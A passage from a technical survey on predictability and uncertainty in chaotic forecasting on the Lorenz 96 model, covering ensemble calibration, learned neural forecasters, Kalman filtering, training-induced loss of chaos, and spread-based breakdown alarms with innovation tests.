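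After one to two units, the interaction became the largest component, as it would in any chaotic system with random terms. Once all 400 forecasts are unrelated, an average of 20 of them has a twentieth of the variance of a single forecast. The perturbations and the random terms then each account for about 5% of the total variance, and the interaction for about 90%. Dividing the variance by source is therefore useful mainly at short lead times.

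The table gives the ensemble mean's error and anomaly correlation after five time units, and the result of the binned test at lead times of one to three units. For the test, Kühbacher and colleagues divided 2,400 records into 24 groups.

| Parameterization | Error | Anomaly correlation | Spread compared with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 5.30 | 0.19 | Clearly too small |
| Bayesian polynomial | 5.29 | 0.19 | Clearly too small |
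| Polynomial with red noise | 4.83 | 0.31 | Close; the best match at two and three units |
| Flow, red noise added after training | 4.69 | 0.38 | Close at one unit, fairly close at two, too small at three |
| Flow with memory learned in training | 4.72 | 0.37 | Close at one unit, roughly consistent at three |
| Flow using one previous state, with red noise | 4.75 | 0.37 | Clearly too small |

Predicting the climatological mean would give an error of about 5.07. After 25 days, the polynomial without random terms had a larger error than that, and the best flow's error was only 7% smaller. The flows reduced the error by up to 3% compared with the polynomial with red noise, but they were less well calibrated. Adding memory to a flow brought its spread closer to its error, so memory seems to matter more for calibration than a flexible network does.

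Every ensemble became more underdispersive between one and two time units, as the spread grew more slowly than the error. This may be partly because all the simplified models had a slightly smaller climatological standard deviation than the truth, which limits how large their spread can become. This limit matters most near saturation, so it probably does not explain the whole shortfall at one or two time units.

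The experiment probably also understates the problem. Kühbacher and colleagues centred the perturbed copies on the true starting state, so the ensemble mean began only about 0.06 from the truth, while the spread was 0.25. A forecaster working from an imperfect analysis would have the same spread and a larger error. The ranking of the parameterizations may still hold, but even the polynomial with red noise would probably be more overconfident in a real forecast than it was in this test.

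Lorenz 96 also suits simple formulas, because its large variables have a nearly Gaussian climatology that a cubic polynomial reproduces well. Kühbacher and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to full weather models, where flexible networks could help more. Their results still make the polynomial with red noise a sensible baseline for any new parameterization tested on Lorenz 96. They also show why a study should report calibration and error separately, since the parameterization with the smallest error, the flow with red noise added after training, already had too little spread three time units ahead.

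## Uncertainty in forecasters learned from data

A learned forecaster is a function, usually a neural network, that researchers fit to past states until it predicts the next state well. It is not given the system's equations. To forecast further ahead, researchers feed each prediction back in as the next input, which is called a rollout. In the previous section's ensembles, members spread apart mostly because the forecasting model amplified the small differences between them. A network amplifies these differences correctly only if it has learned how errors grow, and training on past states alone does not guarantee that.

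### How far ahead learned forecasters reach

In the 2026 studies that allow an estimate, networks follow the Lorenz 96 model for roughly one to three Lyapunov times. Nayanananda and Xie (2026), in *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, trained networks that output a rate of change, which a numerical solver turns into a forecast. Their Lorenz 96 system had λ₁ = 1.71 per time unit, close to the standard ring's 1.65. The networks whose forecasts stayed valid for more than one Lyapunov time also stayed bounded in much longer runs. They also tried longer training rollouts from states where errors grow slowly. These rollouts covered more data and took more computation, but did not consistently improve the forecasts.

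*Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (2026) averages the forecasts of several reservoir computers. A reservoir computer feeds its input into a large, fixed random network, and training adjusts only the final layer, which reads out the forecast. The average followed the true Lorenz 96 trajectory for at least 2.5 Lyapunov times before errors became noticeable, a vaguer criterion than a numerical threshold. Its error grew more slowly than that of the individual members, as expected, because averaging lowers the level at which error saturates. During the first Lyapunov time, the error grew much faster than λ₁ implies. The study attributes this to the system's many dimensions, but an imperfect model that keeps adding new error would also cause rapid early growth.

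In *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem*, Calvello, Carlson and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the standard ring, with N = 40 and F = 8. Given noise-free values from 30 of the 40 sites over five time units, it predicted the next 0.2 units, which is one day or a third of a Lyapunov time. When it was run repeatedly on its own predictions, the forecast diverged from the truth after a handful of these steps. If a handful means about five, that is 1.7 Lyapunov times, but this figure is rough because they set no error threshold.

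Noise in the observations would limit even a perfect forecaster to about this range. If a forecast starts from a single observation with an error of 0.1σ, the error grows to 0.3σ after about ln 3 = 1.1 Lyapunov times and to 0.5σ after ln 5 = 1.6. One Lyapunov time, which *Position* describes as desirable, is therefore a demanding target for noisy data. The longer horizons it lists come from five studies, published between 2018 and 2025, that all used noise-free data.

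Some newer forecasters learn from many chaotic systems, then forecast an unfamiliar one from a stretch of its data without further training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, trained such a model on about 20,000 synthetic systems and tested it on Lorenz 96 at nine forcings from F = 14 to F = 62. The model predicted 512 steps from the previous 512. Its percentage error was similar to that of Panda, an earlier model of this kind, at the weaker forcings, and grew less as F rose. An average error over 512 steps cannot give a predictability horizon, because it does not show when each forecast crossed an error threshold. All nine forcings are also well above the usual F = 8. At F = 14, the Lyapunov time is already about half that of the standard ring, according to the formula in *Extensive Chaos in the Lorenz-96 Model*.

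Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, describe DynaMix, a much smaller model with about 10,000 parameters. They trained it on 34 three-variable systems, and it also worked on a six-variable Lorenz 96 ring. They judged it mainly by whether long runs visited the same states and oscillated at the same frequencies as the true system. Over 54 test systems, its errors ten steps ahead were about as small as those of the best competing models. A six-variable ring is easier to predict than the standard one, since Schötz and Boers estimate its λ₁ at 0.946 for F = 8, little more than half the standard value.

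Good long-run statistics don't show how long a forecast stays accurate. The transformer of Calvello and colleagues lost the true trajectory within days, yet over 500 steps, or 100 time units, its values had almost the same distribution as the true ones. One-step accuracy is an equally poor guide. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), networks trained to step Lorenz 96 forwards or backwards had similar one-step errors, with ratios between 0.90 and 1.13 in all but one case, but behaved quite differently in rollouts.

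The same study gives one Lyapunov time as about 0.04 time units, compared with 0.61 on the standard ring. It derives this figure from a finite-time exponent, which tends to exceed λ₁ over short intervals and so give a shorter Lyapunov time. Fast variables in the system could shorten it further. A forecast lasting one time unit would span 25 Lyapunov times by this figure and 1.6 by the standard one.

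Forecasting from data alone is older than neural networks. Lorenz's 1969 search for analogues was an early example, and Calvello and colleagues attribute its limited use to a lack of data. The oldest of the five long-horizon studies in *Position* is by Pathak and colleagues, from 2018. In 2021, Chen and Li's *BAMCAFE* forecast the two-scale Lorenz 96 model with a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, and examined how uncertain the forecasts were.

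### Getting a variance from a network

The simplest way is to have the network output a variance v alongside its forecast μ. Training then minimizes the average of

½ ln v + (x − μ)²/(2v),

where x is the value that actually occurred. This is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian forecast, up to a constant. Suppose that the network forecasts 2.0 and the truth is 3.0. The score is 1.31 with v = 0.25 and 0.50 with v = 1, so the wider forecast wins. If the truth is 2.1, the scores are −0.67 and 0.005, and the narrower forecast wins. Over many similar states, the best v is the average squared error in those states.

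This variance covers a single step. For a longer forecast, the program draws a random value from the predicted distribution, uses it as the next input, and repeats this for many ensemble members. The method can capture noise in the data, but the network may output a small variance for a state unlike those in its training data, because its training included no errors on such states.

Disagreement among several separately trained networks can reveal that kind of ignorance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) applies this idea to El Niño using deep ensembles, which are groups of networks that are trained independently on the same data and each predict a variance with their forecast. Suppose that three networks forecast 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 at one site, with variances of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.12. The average forecast is 2.3, and the average variance is 0.10, which represents the noise the networks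 predict. The variance of the three forecasts is 0.06, which represents their disagreement. The total variance is 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4.

In an ensemble rollout, each network starts its next step from its own forecast, so chaos amplifies their disagreement. But networks with the same design and training data can share a fault. If they all learn error growth that is too slow, their forecasts will stay too close together. *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on an equation for how two materials separate. The ensembles generally gave reliable estimates of the overall size of errors across a set of cases, which is easier than predicting which cases will have large errors.

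In *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*, Scher and Messori (2020) compared four ways of building an ensemble from a network that forecasts the 500 hPa height. They retrained the network from scratch, switched off random parts of it, added random errors to the starting state, or perturbed that state in the directions in which errors grow fastest. For the last method they used the singular vectors of the network's Jacobian, which training software can compute automatically. All four ensemble means beat the single forecast, and retraining helped most. The correlation between spread and error was similar to that of a conventional US ensemble, although the network's forecasts were much less accurate.

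Chen and Li combined two sources of uncertainty. They started their recurrent network from many possible recent histories consistent with the observations and measured the spread of its forecasts. They then added the distribution of the network's errors on data held back from training, which accounts for errors common to all the forecasts. If the same error distribution is used for every forecast, however, only the spread can show that one day's forecast is more uncertain than another's.

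The last approach carries a full covariance matrix forward with the forecast. The matrix, Σ, holds the variance of the error at each site and the covariances between sites. An extended Kalman filter does this for a learned model in four steps:

1. **Forecast.** Apply the network F to the current estimate z to get the forecast F(z).
2. **Carry the uncertainty forward.** Compute Σ⁻ = JΣJᵀ + Γ. Here J is the network's Jacobian at z, and Γ is the covariance of random pushes that the network does not predict.
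3. **Compare with the observation.** The innovation is x − F(z). If the observations cover every variable, its covariance is Ω = Σ⁻ + Λ, where Λ is the covariance of the observation noise.
4. **Correct.** The gain is K = Σ⁻Ω⁻¹. The new estimate is F(z) + K(x − F(z)), and its covariance is (I − K)Σ⁻.

For a single variable, take Σ = 0.04, Γ = 0.01 and Λ = 0.04. In an unstable state, where an error grows by a factor of 1.5 in one step, the forecast variance is 1.5² × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. In a calm state, where the error shrinks to 0.8 times its size, the variance is 0.036. The gains are 0.71 and 0.47, so the filter moves further towards the observation when its forecast is less certain. After the correction, the variances are 0.029 and 0.019.

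A rule that takes less computation leaves out the Jacobian and uses Σ⁻ = Σ + Γ. The forecast variance is then 0.05 in both states. Training could raise Γ to 0.028, which gives a variance of 0.068 in both states, the average of 0.10 and 0.036. This variance is correct on average if the states are equally common, but the forecaster is still overconfident in the unstable state, and its variance in the calm state is nearly twice what it should be.

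For longer forecasts, the program repeats only the first two steps, which multiplies the Jacobians together as in the calculation of local growth rates. The result is accurate only while errors are small, because the formula's error estimate keeps growing after real errors have saturated. The amount of computation also rises with the cube of the number of variables, so large weather models use ensembles instead.

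### Better scores with worse dynamics

Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, tested how training a network to estimate its own uncertainty affects its dynamics. They simulated a Lorenz 96 ring with 20 variables and F = 8 at steps of 0.04 time units. They added random pushes to the system and random errors to the observations, both at a level of 0.1 relative to each variable's standard deviation. For the pushes, this comes to about 0.02 per step.

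Herz and colleagues first trained 20 recurrent networks, from different random seeds, to forecast 80,000 noisy observations without any uncertainty. They then gave each network the noise terms Γ and Λ and trained copies of it in four ways, combining two choices of score with two choices of how the variance grew. The score came either from long forecasts without corrections or from one-step forecasts that a Kalman filter corrected after each observation. The variance grew either through the Jacobian or by the fixed rule Σ + Γ. In a fifth version, they froze the network and adjusted only the noise terms, using the filter's score. They call the combination of filter and Jacobian KAFFEE and propose it as the remedy for the problems they found.

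### Why long forecasts penalize correct chaos

For a forecast with error e and covariance Ω, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

½ ln det Ω + ½ eᵀΩ⁻¹e.

The second term penalizes errors that are large for the stated uncertainty. The first penalizes uncertainty through the determinant, which measures the volume of the predicted cloud of states. In a chaotic system that volume should grow, because a correct Jacobian stretches the cloud in every unstable direction. Once the stretching outweighs the noise, each unstable direction adds its exponent times the lead time to the first term. On this ring, the positive exponents sum to about 4.9 per time unit. Over the 32 steps that Herz and colleagues scored, or about two Lyapunov times, correct growth can add as much as 6 to the penalty, which a network with weaker growth avoids.

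The penalty is harmless if the predicted variance is right. With a true mean squared error S and a predicted variance V, the average score for one variable is ½ ln V + S/(2V), which is lowest at V = S. The penalty causes a problem when the linear formula predicts more growth than occurs. On the standard ring, an error of 0.2 that grows at the rate λ₁ would reach 10.9 after four Lyapunov times, but real errors saturate at 5.1. The average score is then 2.50 with the correct exponent. With an exponent 19% too small, the predicted error is 5.1 and the score falls to 2.13, so training would push the model toward the wrong dynamics.

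Herz and colleagues show the effect on the tent map, a one-variable system that multiplies small errors by its slope at every step. Scoring 25-step forecasts with the linear formula favoured a slope smaller than the true value of 1.8, while the filter's one-step scores recovered the true slope. A filter still penalizes error growth, but only over the single step since the last correction. Herz and colleagues attribute the bias to forcing a distorted cloud of states into a Gaussian that grows linearly, rather than to likelihood itself, since the exact likelihood of a correct model would favour the true system.

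The error term can also favour weak dynamics, because at long lead times always predicting the climatological mean gives a smaller error than a realistic forecast does. On Lorenz's three-variable 1963 model, Herz and colleagues found that the error term caused the loss of chaos when the variance followed the fixed rule.

### Three ways to fail

The table gives the median results for the 20 networks. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, the average distance between the ensemble members and the observation minus half the average distance between pairs of members, and lower is better. Herz and colleagues computed it with 200 members four steps ahead, a quarter of a Lyapunov time. The next column gives the error in the sum of the positive exponents, which they computed without the noise terms to describe the network's own dynamics. The last column is explained below.

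| Training | Forecast score | Error in sum of positive exponents | Agreement with true local growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, noise terms adjusted | 0.545 | 2.77 | 0.28 |
| Long forecasts, Jacobian | 0.956 | 4.87 | 0.32 |
| Long forecasts, fixed rule | 1.527 | 4.87 | 0 |
| Filter, fixed rule | 0.569 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Filter, Jacobian (KAFFEE) | 0.551 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Networks trained on long forecasts with the Jacobian lost their chaotic behaviour, which Herz and colleagues call core collapse. The error of 4.87 equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, so the trained networks had no unstable directions left. The collapse was easy to miss because runs with the noise terms switched on kept becoming more realistic late in training. On the Lorenz 1963 model, one collapsed network settled to a single state without noise, but with noise it traced out something like the usual butterfly-shaped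 attractor.

With long forecasts and the fixed rule, training raised the observation noise to 0.29, compared with 0.10 under KAFFEE, and the larger noise absorbed the network's errors. These networks were also no longer chaotic. A user who saw only the fitted noise might wrongly conclude that the instruments were poor.

The filter with the fixed rule had the most accurate exponents, and its forecast score was only 3% worse than KAFFEE's. But its uncertainty was the same in calm and unstable states, so the filter was overconfident when errors grew fastest. Herz and colleagues call this blind uncertainty.

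They measured it by comparing the network's error growth with the true system's. At each step, they moved the filter's current covariance forward once with the network's Jacobian and once with the true one, without adding noise, and recorded how much the variance at each site grew in each case. The agreement is the rank correlation between the two sets of growth factors over 20 sites and 4,000 steps, which is 1 if the network ranks them in exactly the right order.

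KAFFEE scored 0.53. The fixed rule scored zero by definition, because a variance that never changes with the state cannot correlate with anything. Long forecasts with the Jacobian scored 0.32, which shows that networks can still rank local growth partly correctly after they stop being chaotic. When Herz and colleagues lengthened the interval between corrections to as much as one Lyapunov time, this score fell towards zero, while KAFFEE's stayed high.

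### When adjusting the noise is enough

Frozen networks did as well as KAFFEE or better in several tests. On the 20-variable ring, their forecast score was 0.545 and KAFFEE's was 0.551, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the two scores. KAFFEE had a better likelihood and much more accurate Lyapunov exponents. The original networks had underestimated the sum of the positive exponents by more than half, and adjusting the noise terms could not correct that.

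On the 1963 model, the original networks were close to the truth, and retraining made them worse. The frozen version had a better score than KAFFEE (0.82 against 0.94) and a better likelihood. A measure of the difference between the network's attractor and the true one rose from 0.36 to 1.35 under KAFFEE. Agreement with true local growth was nearly as high for the frozen version (0.74) as for KAFFEE (0.78), so a good network's Jacobian already supplies most of the information about local growth.

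Herz and colleagues also adapted DynaMix to 13 three-variable systems that it had not seen in training. They gave it 2,000 observations of each, with 10% noise, and trained it for 50 steps. The median negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.254 for KAFFEE, 0.255 for the filter with the fixed rule and 0.276 for the frozen version, with uncertainties of about 0.10. The two versions trained on long forecasts scored 0.555 and 0.700, and the mismatch between their attractors and the true ones rose by 30% and 43%. Training on long forecasts was clearly harmful, but KAFFEE's score was too close to the fixed rule's to favour the Jacobian. The comparison may understate the Jacobian's benefit, because DynaMix's Jacobian was only approximate.

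### What an average score cannot show

A good average score does not show that a forecaster's uncertainty rises when its error does. On the 20-variable ring, the filter with the fixed rule stayed close to KAFFEE in both scores at every lead time up to one Lyapunov time, although its uncertainty could not respond to the state. A small gap is expected, since even the perfect ensemble in Grimit and Mass's simulation gained only 6% over a fixed error distribution. Most days are near average, so a forecaster can miss the few dangerous ones without its average score getting much worse.

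The binned test from the previous section exposes this fault immediately, because forecasts that all have the same variance can't be sorted into bins. Herz and colleagues' agreement measure can't replace that test, because it compares the network's error growth with the true growth and doesn't use actual errors. A forecaster could rank local growth correctly and still predict variances that are all too small. The measure also needs the true Jacobian, which is available only in simulations. For real data, Herz and colleagues suggest checking how quickly the spread grows when the filter misses some observations, or testing the innovations.

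A learned forecaster also needs a check on its dynamics without the noise terms. A twin experiment with the network gives its λ₁, which should match the true system's. If the network's exponents are already right, adjusting only its noise terms is worth trying before retraining, since this took less computation in Herz and colleagues' tests and cannot damage the dynamics.

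## Using stated uncertainty as an alarm

A forecaster can treat a large spread at some lead time as an early warning that its error there is probably large. Once observations arrive, it can check whether the error is larger than its stated uncertainty allowed. It needs both alarms because the early warning is reliable only if the spread is accurate, and the observations can show that the spread is wrong.

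### From spread to a probability of breakdown

Suppose that the ensemble mean is the forecast, and that its error at one site is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the spread s. The probability that the error passes a threshold E_c in either direction is

P = 2[1 − Φ(E_c/s)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With the threshold at 2.55, half the saturation level on the standard ring, a spread of 1.0 gives a probability of about 1% and a spread of 2.5 gives 31%.

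The earlier horizons used a different event, based on the root-mean-square error over the whole ring. If the ring has m independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the sum of their squares divided by s² follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of m squared standard normal variables. The table compares the two events using m = 10 as an example. This is smaller than the number of sites because errors at different sites are partly correlated.

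| Spread | One site's error passes 2.55 | Ring's root-mean-square error passes 2.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 41% |
| 3.0 | 40% | 70% |
| 3.6 | 48% | 89% |

As the spread doubles from 1.5 to 3.0, the ring-wide probability rises from almost nothing to 70%.

The spread may need correcting before it goes into the formula. If the binned test shows that errors are typically 1.3 times the spread, the formula should use 1.3s instead of s, which raises the probability at a spread of 1.0 from 1% to 5%. For a single member, whose error is √2 times the spread, the probability at a spread of 2.5 is 47%.

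Counting the members that lie more than 2.55 from the mean avoids the Gaussian assumption, but it needs a large ensemble. According to Palmer, the number of members should be much larger than one divided by the probability of the event. Estimating a 1% risk this way would therefore take many more than 100 members.

### Choosing the alarm level

The right alarm level depends on the costs of a miss and a false alarm. In Palmer's simple decision model, a precaution costs C, and a breakdown without it causes a loss L. If the probability of a breakdown is P, doing nothing costs PL on average, so the user should take the precaution when P is greater than C/L.

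If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the alarm should sound when the probability reaches 10%. For one site and an error threshold of 2.55, that happens at a spread of 1.55. If the precaution costs half the loss, the required spread is 3.78. The ensemble's spread levels off at about 3.6, so at that cost a warning about one site never justifies the precaution.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are reliable. Palmer examined six-day ECMWF forecasts of temperatures at least 4°C above normal and found them highly reliable overall. But when the forecast probability was 80% to 90%, the event happened only about 72% of the time. A user whose precaution cost 80% of the potential loss would have lost money by acting on those forecasts.

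### Scoring the alarm

Two rates describe how well an alarm performs at a given level:

- **Hit rate.** The share of breakdowns that the alarm preceded.
- **False-alarm rate.** The share of forecasts without a breakdown for which the alarm sounded anyway.

Alarms based on spread can often be false even when the spread is exactly right. Suppose that 100 forecasts for one site have a spread of 1.0 and another 100 have a spread of 2.5, and that these spreads are exactly right. About one forecast in the first group breaks down, and about 31 in the second. An alarm that sounds for every forecast in the second group catches 31 of the 32 breakdowns, a hit rate of 97%. It also sounds for 69 of the 168 forecasts that don't break down, a false-alarm rate of 41%. This means that 69 of its 100 alarms are false.

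This alarm is still worthwhile if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. The 100 precautions cost as much as ten losses, and the missed breakdown adds one, for a total of 11. Always taking the precaution would cost 20, and never taking it would cost 32. If the precaution costs half the loss, following the alarm costs 51, so the user would do better to ignore it and bear the 32.

Lowering the alarm level raises both rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every level gives a curve called the relative operating characteristic. The area under it is 1 for a perfect alarm and 0.5 for one that sounds at random. In the example, which has only one useful level, the area is 0.78.

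The curve depends only on how the alarm ranks the forecasts, so it can't detect wrong probabilities. The Brier score can, because it is the average of (P − v)², where v is 1 if the breakdown happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, the correct probabilities of 1% and 31% give a score of 0.112, while always stating the average risk of 16% gives 0.134. Stating 2% and 62% instead would leave the curve unchanged but raise the Brier score to 0.160, which is worse than always stating the average.

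### Comparing predicted and actual breakdown times

An alarm can also predict when a forecast will fail. *Data-driven characterization of spatiotemporal chaos using ensemble reservoir computing* (2026) does this for the logistic map, a chaotic system with one variable. It sets a threshold of 0.1 for both the forecast error and the ensemble's standard deviation, and treats a forecast as unreliable once either exceeds it. In its two examples, the forecasts stay accurate for quite different lengths of time, and the standard deviation passes the threshold as they fail.

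Two examples can show that the method is plausible, but not how often it works. A fuller test on the Lorenz 96 ring would take four steps:

1. Start ensembles from several hundred states spaced well apart on the attractor.
2. For each one, record the lead time at which the spread first passes the threshold, and the lead time at which the error does.
3. Compute the median difference between the two times, which shows whether the alarm is usually early or late, and the rank correlation between them.
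4. Compare the average size of the difference with that of a forecaster that always predicts the average breakdown time.

Forecasts that never pass the threshold during the run need a separate count. Leaving them out would make breakdowns look earlier than they are.

An ensemble spread that is slightly too small can delay the alarm by days. Suppose the error of the ensemble mean follows the quadratic law with λ₁ = 1.65 and levels off at 3.6. If the spread is always 20% smaller than the error, it crosses a threshold of 2.55 about 3.5 days after the error does. A lower threshold shortens the delay, to one day at 1.08 (0.3σ), because errors grow faster relative to their size when they are further from saturation.

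### Testing the innovations

When observations arrive, the forecaster can test whether its innovations are larger than it predicted. Let ν be the list of innovations and Ω their predicted covariance (forecast uncertainty plus observation noise). The test value is

q = νᵀΩ⁻¹ν.

For a single variable, q is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance. If the stated uncertainty is right, the average of ννᵀ is Ω, so the average of q is the trace of Ω⁻¹Ω, which is m, the number of observed variables. If the innovations are also Gaussian, q follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. With all 40 sites observed, q then has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8.9, and about 1% of values exceed 64.

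The matrix Ω lets the test detect unlikely combinations of errors. Suppose two sites each have a predicted innovation variance of 0.29, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Innovations of 0.5 at both sites give q = 1.0, which is unremarkable for two variables. Innovations of 0.5 and −0.5 give q = 8.6, and a value that high or higher would occur only 1.3% of the time.

A small ensemble estimates this covariance poorly, because chance produces false correlations between distant sites. In *Auto-differentiable data assimilation*, Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2026) used two standard corrections to run a 200-site ring with only 25 members. Tapering reduces the covariances between distant sites towards zero, and inflation multiplies the whole matrix by a factor slightly above one. The test then checks the corrected covariance, not the raw spread.

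### What a long run of high values means

A single high value may come from a faulty instrument, an unusually unstable day or chance, but a long run of high values means that the forecaster has been underestimating the size of its innovations. Averaging makes this easier to see. Suppose that the true innovation variance is 25% larger than predicted, so that q averages 50. Even a correct forecaster produces a single value above 50 more than one time in ten. But over 20 six-hourly observations, or five days, a correct forecaster's average q has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 2, so an average of 50 is five standard deviations too high.

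*Covariance-Informed Ensemble Score Filtering* (2026) uses a similar ratio of actual to predicted innovation variance. A ratio that stays above 1 is consistent with too little spread, and one that stays below 1 means the predicted variance is too large. The ratio is noisy from one observation time to the next, so the method uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent values.

Too little spread, understated observation noise and a wrong forecasting model all raise q. The pattern can help separate these causes. High values from one site suggest a bad instrument, while innovations with the same sign across the whole ring suggest a wrong forcing.

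Filters often discard observations that are too far from the forecast, and this can hide the warning. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the average q can't be interpreted in the usual way once a filter has screened the observations. Suppose a filter observes two variables and rejects any observation with q above 5.99, which should happen 5% of the time. If its uncertainty is right, the accepted values average 1.7 instead of 2. If the true innovation variance is twice the predicted one, the average is 4 over all values but only 2.3 over the accepted ones, which looks almost normal. The share of rejected observations is a better alarm here because it rises from 5% to 22%.

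Normal test values don't prove the model is right either. Adrian and colleagues note that the choice of covariance and inflation can partly compensate for errors in the forecasting model. A filter tuned to match its innovations may therefore pass the test with the wrong equations, and its forecasts could still fail at longer lead times.

### Evidence from Lorenz 96

The 1% figure depends on the errors being Gaussian. Adrian and colleagues checked this on the 40-site ring with F = 8, for forecasts of 0.05 time units, or six hours. They plotted the quantiles of the forecast errors against those of a normal distribution and found a close match, which supports using the test at that interval. However, the plot treats each site's error separately, and q also depends on how errors at different sites combine.

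Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, tested filters on a 60-site ring whose true forcing switched at random between two patterns. In the first, the forcing was 8 at every site. In the second, each site had its own value, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 8 and standard deviation 1. Each pattern lasted 0.4 time units, or two days, on average. The filters' model always used a forcing of 8, and the filters received noisy observations of every site throughout a run of 40 time units.

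The filters also assumed random model errors with a standard deviation of only 0.002 per step, which add up to about 0.03 per site over an average two-day spell. A typical forcing error of 1 would push a site about 0.4 away from the forecast in the same time, before chaos acts on the difference. The assumed model error was therefore about 14 times too small.

A standard Kalman filter cannot correct this, because its covariance does not depend on how far the observations fall from the forecast. Shen and colleagues propose a filter that chooses its covariance by how well it would have predicted the latest observation, with a penalty for moving far from the forecast. In their one-variable formula, with a forecast variance of 0.1 and an observation noise variance of 1, the standard filter always ends with a variance of 0.091. The new filter ends with 0.092 if the observation matches the forecast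 exactly, and with 0.185 if it is off by 3. The larger variance gives the next observation more weight, so the filter can recover quickly if the true system has changed.

On the ring, the new filter tracked the true state more accurately than the standard extended Kalman filter. Two filters designed to resist outliers did worse than the standard one. They rejected several observations in a row because the observations disagreed with the model, so they were slow to adjust to the change. Shen and colleagues had tuned these filters on simulated data that included the switches, an advantage that a forecaster facing an unexpected change would not have.

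Ignoring surprising observations can still be right when the instruments are at fault. In a separate test, the filters tracked a moving object in 500 simulated runs. An outlier-resistant filter had the smallest error when only the observation noise was wrong, but the new filter had the smallest error when the object changed course unexpectedly. A forecaster cannot tell from one surprising observation which situation it is in, so it is safer to increase the uncertainty and wait for the next observation.

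Shen and colleagues measured the error of the state estimates, not how quickly or reliably the larger covariance signalled a switch. Studies that score alarms by hit rate and false-alarm rate are scarce for Lorenz 96 and similar systems. Most related work instead tries to locate a change in the equations:

- *CEBoosting* (2023) doubled the forcing of a Lorenz 96 system from 8 to 16 and made the damping 50% stronger. Its method needed about two time units of data, or ten days, to settle on which terms had changed.
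- *O-MAGIC* (2024) switched Lorenz's 1963 model between chaotic and non-chaotic settings. The estimated probability of a change rose around the true switching times.
- *On-line learning of dynamic systems* (2025) halved one parameter of the 1963 model at time 6 and recovered exactly that time from 2,000 noisy measurements, by finding the switching time that gave the smallest average prediction error.
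- *Residual-loss Anomaly Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) changed a parameter of a Lorenz system twice. It found both changes to within intervals 0.2 time units wide, by looking for places where the data fitted the equations poorly.

A change had happened in all four cases, but a practical alarm must also stay quiet when nothing has changed, which is difficult in a chaotic system. *O-MAGIC* warns that chaotic data can seem to jump while the parameters stay constant, which causes many methods that use only the data to detect false changes. An innovation test is less exposed to this problem because it compares the data with a forecast that already accounts for the chaotic dynamics.

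### How the alarms fail

Ensemble members that all use the same wrong equations can agree closely and still be wrong. In an extreme case, every member starts from the exact true state, but with the forcing set to 7.6 instead of 8. The spread stays at zero, so the stated probability of breakdown is always zero, even though the growth law with a source term predicts that the error will reach half of saturation after about nine days. Adding random terms to the equations or using several different models can restore some of the missing spread.

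The test value q is poor at detecting small errors of this kind. Suppose each site has an observation error of 0.2 and a forecast spread of 0.15, which gives a predicted innovation standard deviation of 0.25. Over six hours, the wrong forcing shifts each site by 0.02, which raises the average of q from 40 to only 40.3. The average innovation is much more sensitive. Over 40 sites and 100 observation times, or 25 days, chance moves it by only about 0.004, so a shift of 0.02 stands out. This calculation treats the innovations as independent and ignores any bias left over from earlier forecasts, although that bias would make the fault easier to find. If the true forcing instead doubled to 16, q would rise by about 100 at the first observation.

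The ensemble can also fail completely. *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* (2015) used six members on a five-site Lorenz 96 ring and found that the estimates from most of the ensemble filters it tested often grew too large for the computer to store. A program should check for this overflow before computing an alarm.

The alarm gives no information after saturation, because every ensemble then has a spread of about 3.6. The probability that one site's error passes 2.55 is 48% every day, so an alarm set to sound above 10% always sounds. Two signs of this problem are that the spread hardly varies between forecasts and that the area under the curve falls to 0.5. A forecaster whose variance doesn't depend on the state of the system has the same problem at every lead time.

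**Non-Gaussian errors.** Palmer describes how a cloud of possible states starts as an ellipsoid and later bends and folds. For weather systems about 1,000 km across, the ellipsoid stage lasts one or two days.

The formula for P can then be badly wrong in either direction. Suppose that at one site half the members lie about 2.7 above the ensemble mean and the other half about 2.7 below it. The spread is 2.7, and the formula gives a 34% chance that the error exceeds 2.55. The error is almost certain to exceed it, because no member is near the mean. If the groups were 2.4 from the mean instead, the formula would give 29%, but almost no outcome would exceed the threshold. Comparing the formula with a direct count of members reveals the problem. In the innovation test, it shows up as an average q close to 40 with far more than 1% of values above 64.

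An error of 0.2 takes 9.7 days to reach 2.55 at F = 8 but only 6.9 days at F = 10, if the saturation level stays the same. A rule tuned at F = 8 to convert today's spread into a remaining lifetime would therefore give warnings almost three days late at F = 10.

An alarm can become less useful when breakdowns become rarer, even if its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The alarm in the earlier example had a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 41%. When 16% of forecasts broke down, 69% of its alarms were false. If only 2% broke down, 95% of its alarms would be false. In this case the forecaster can still act when P exceeds C/L, without changing that threshold, but has to check against recent forecasts that P is still reliable.
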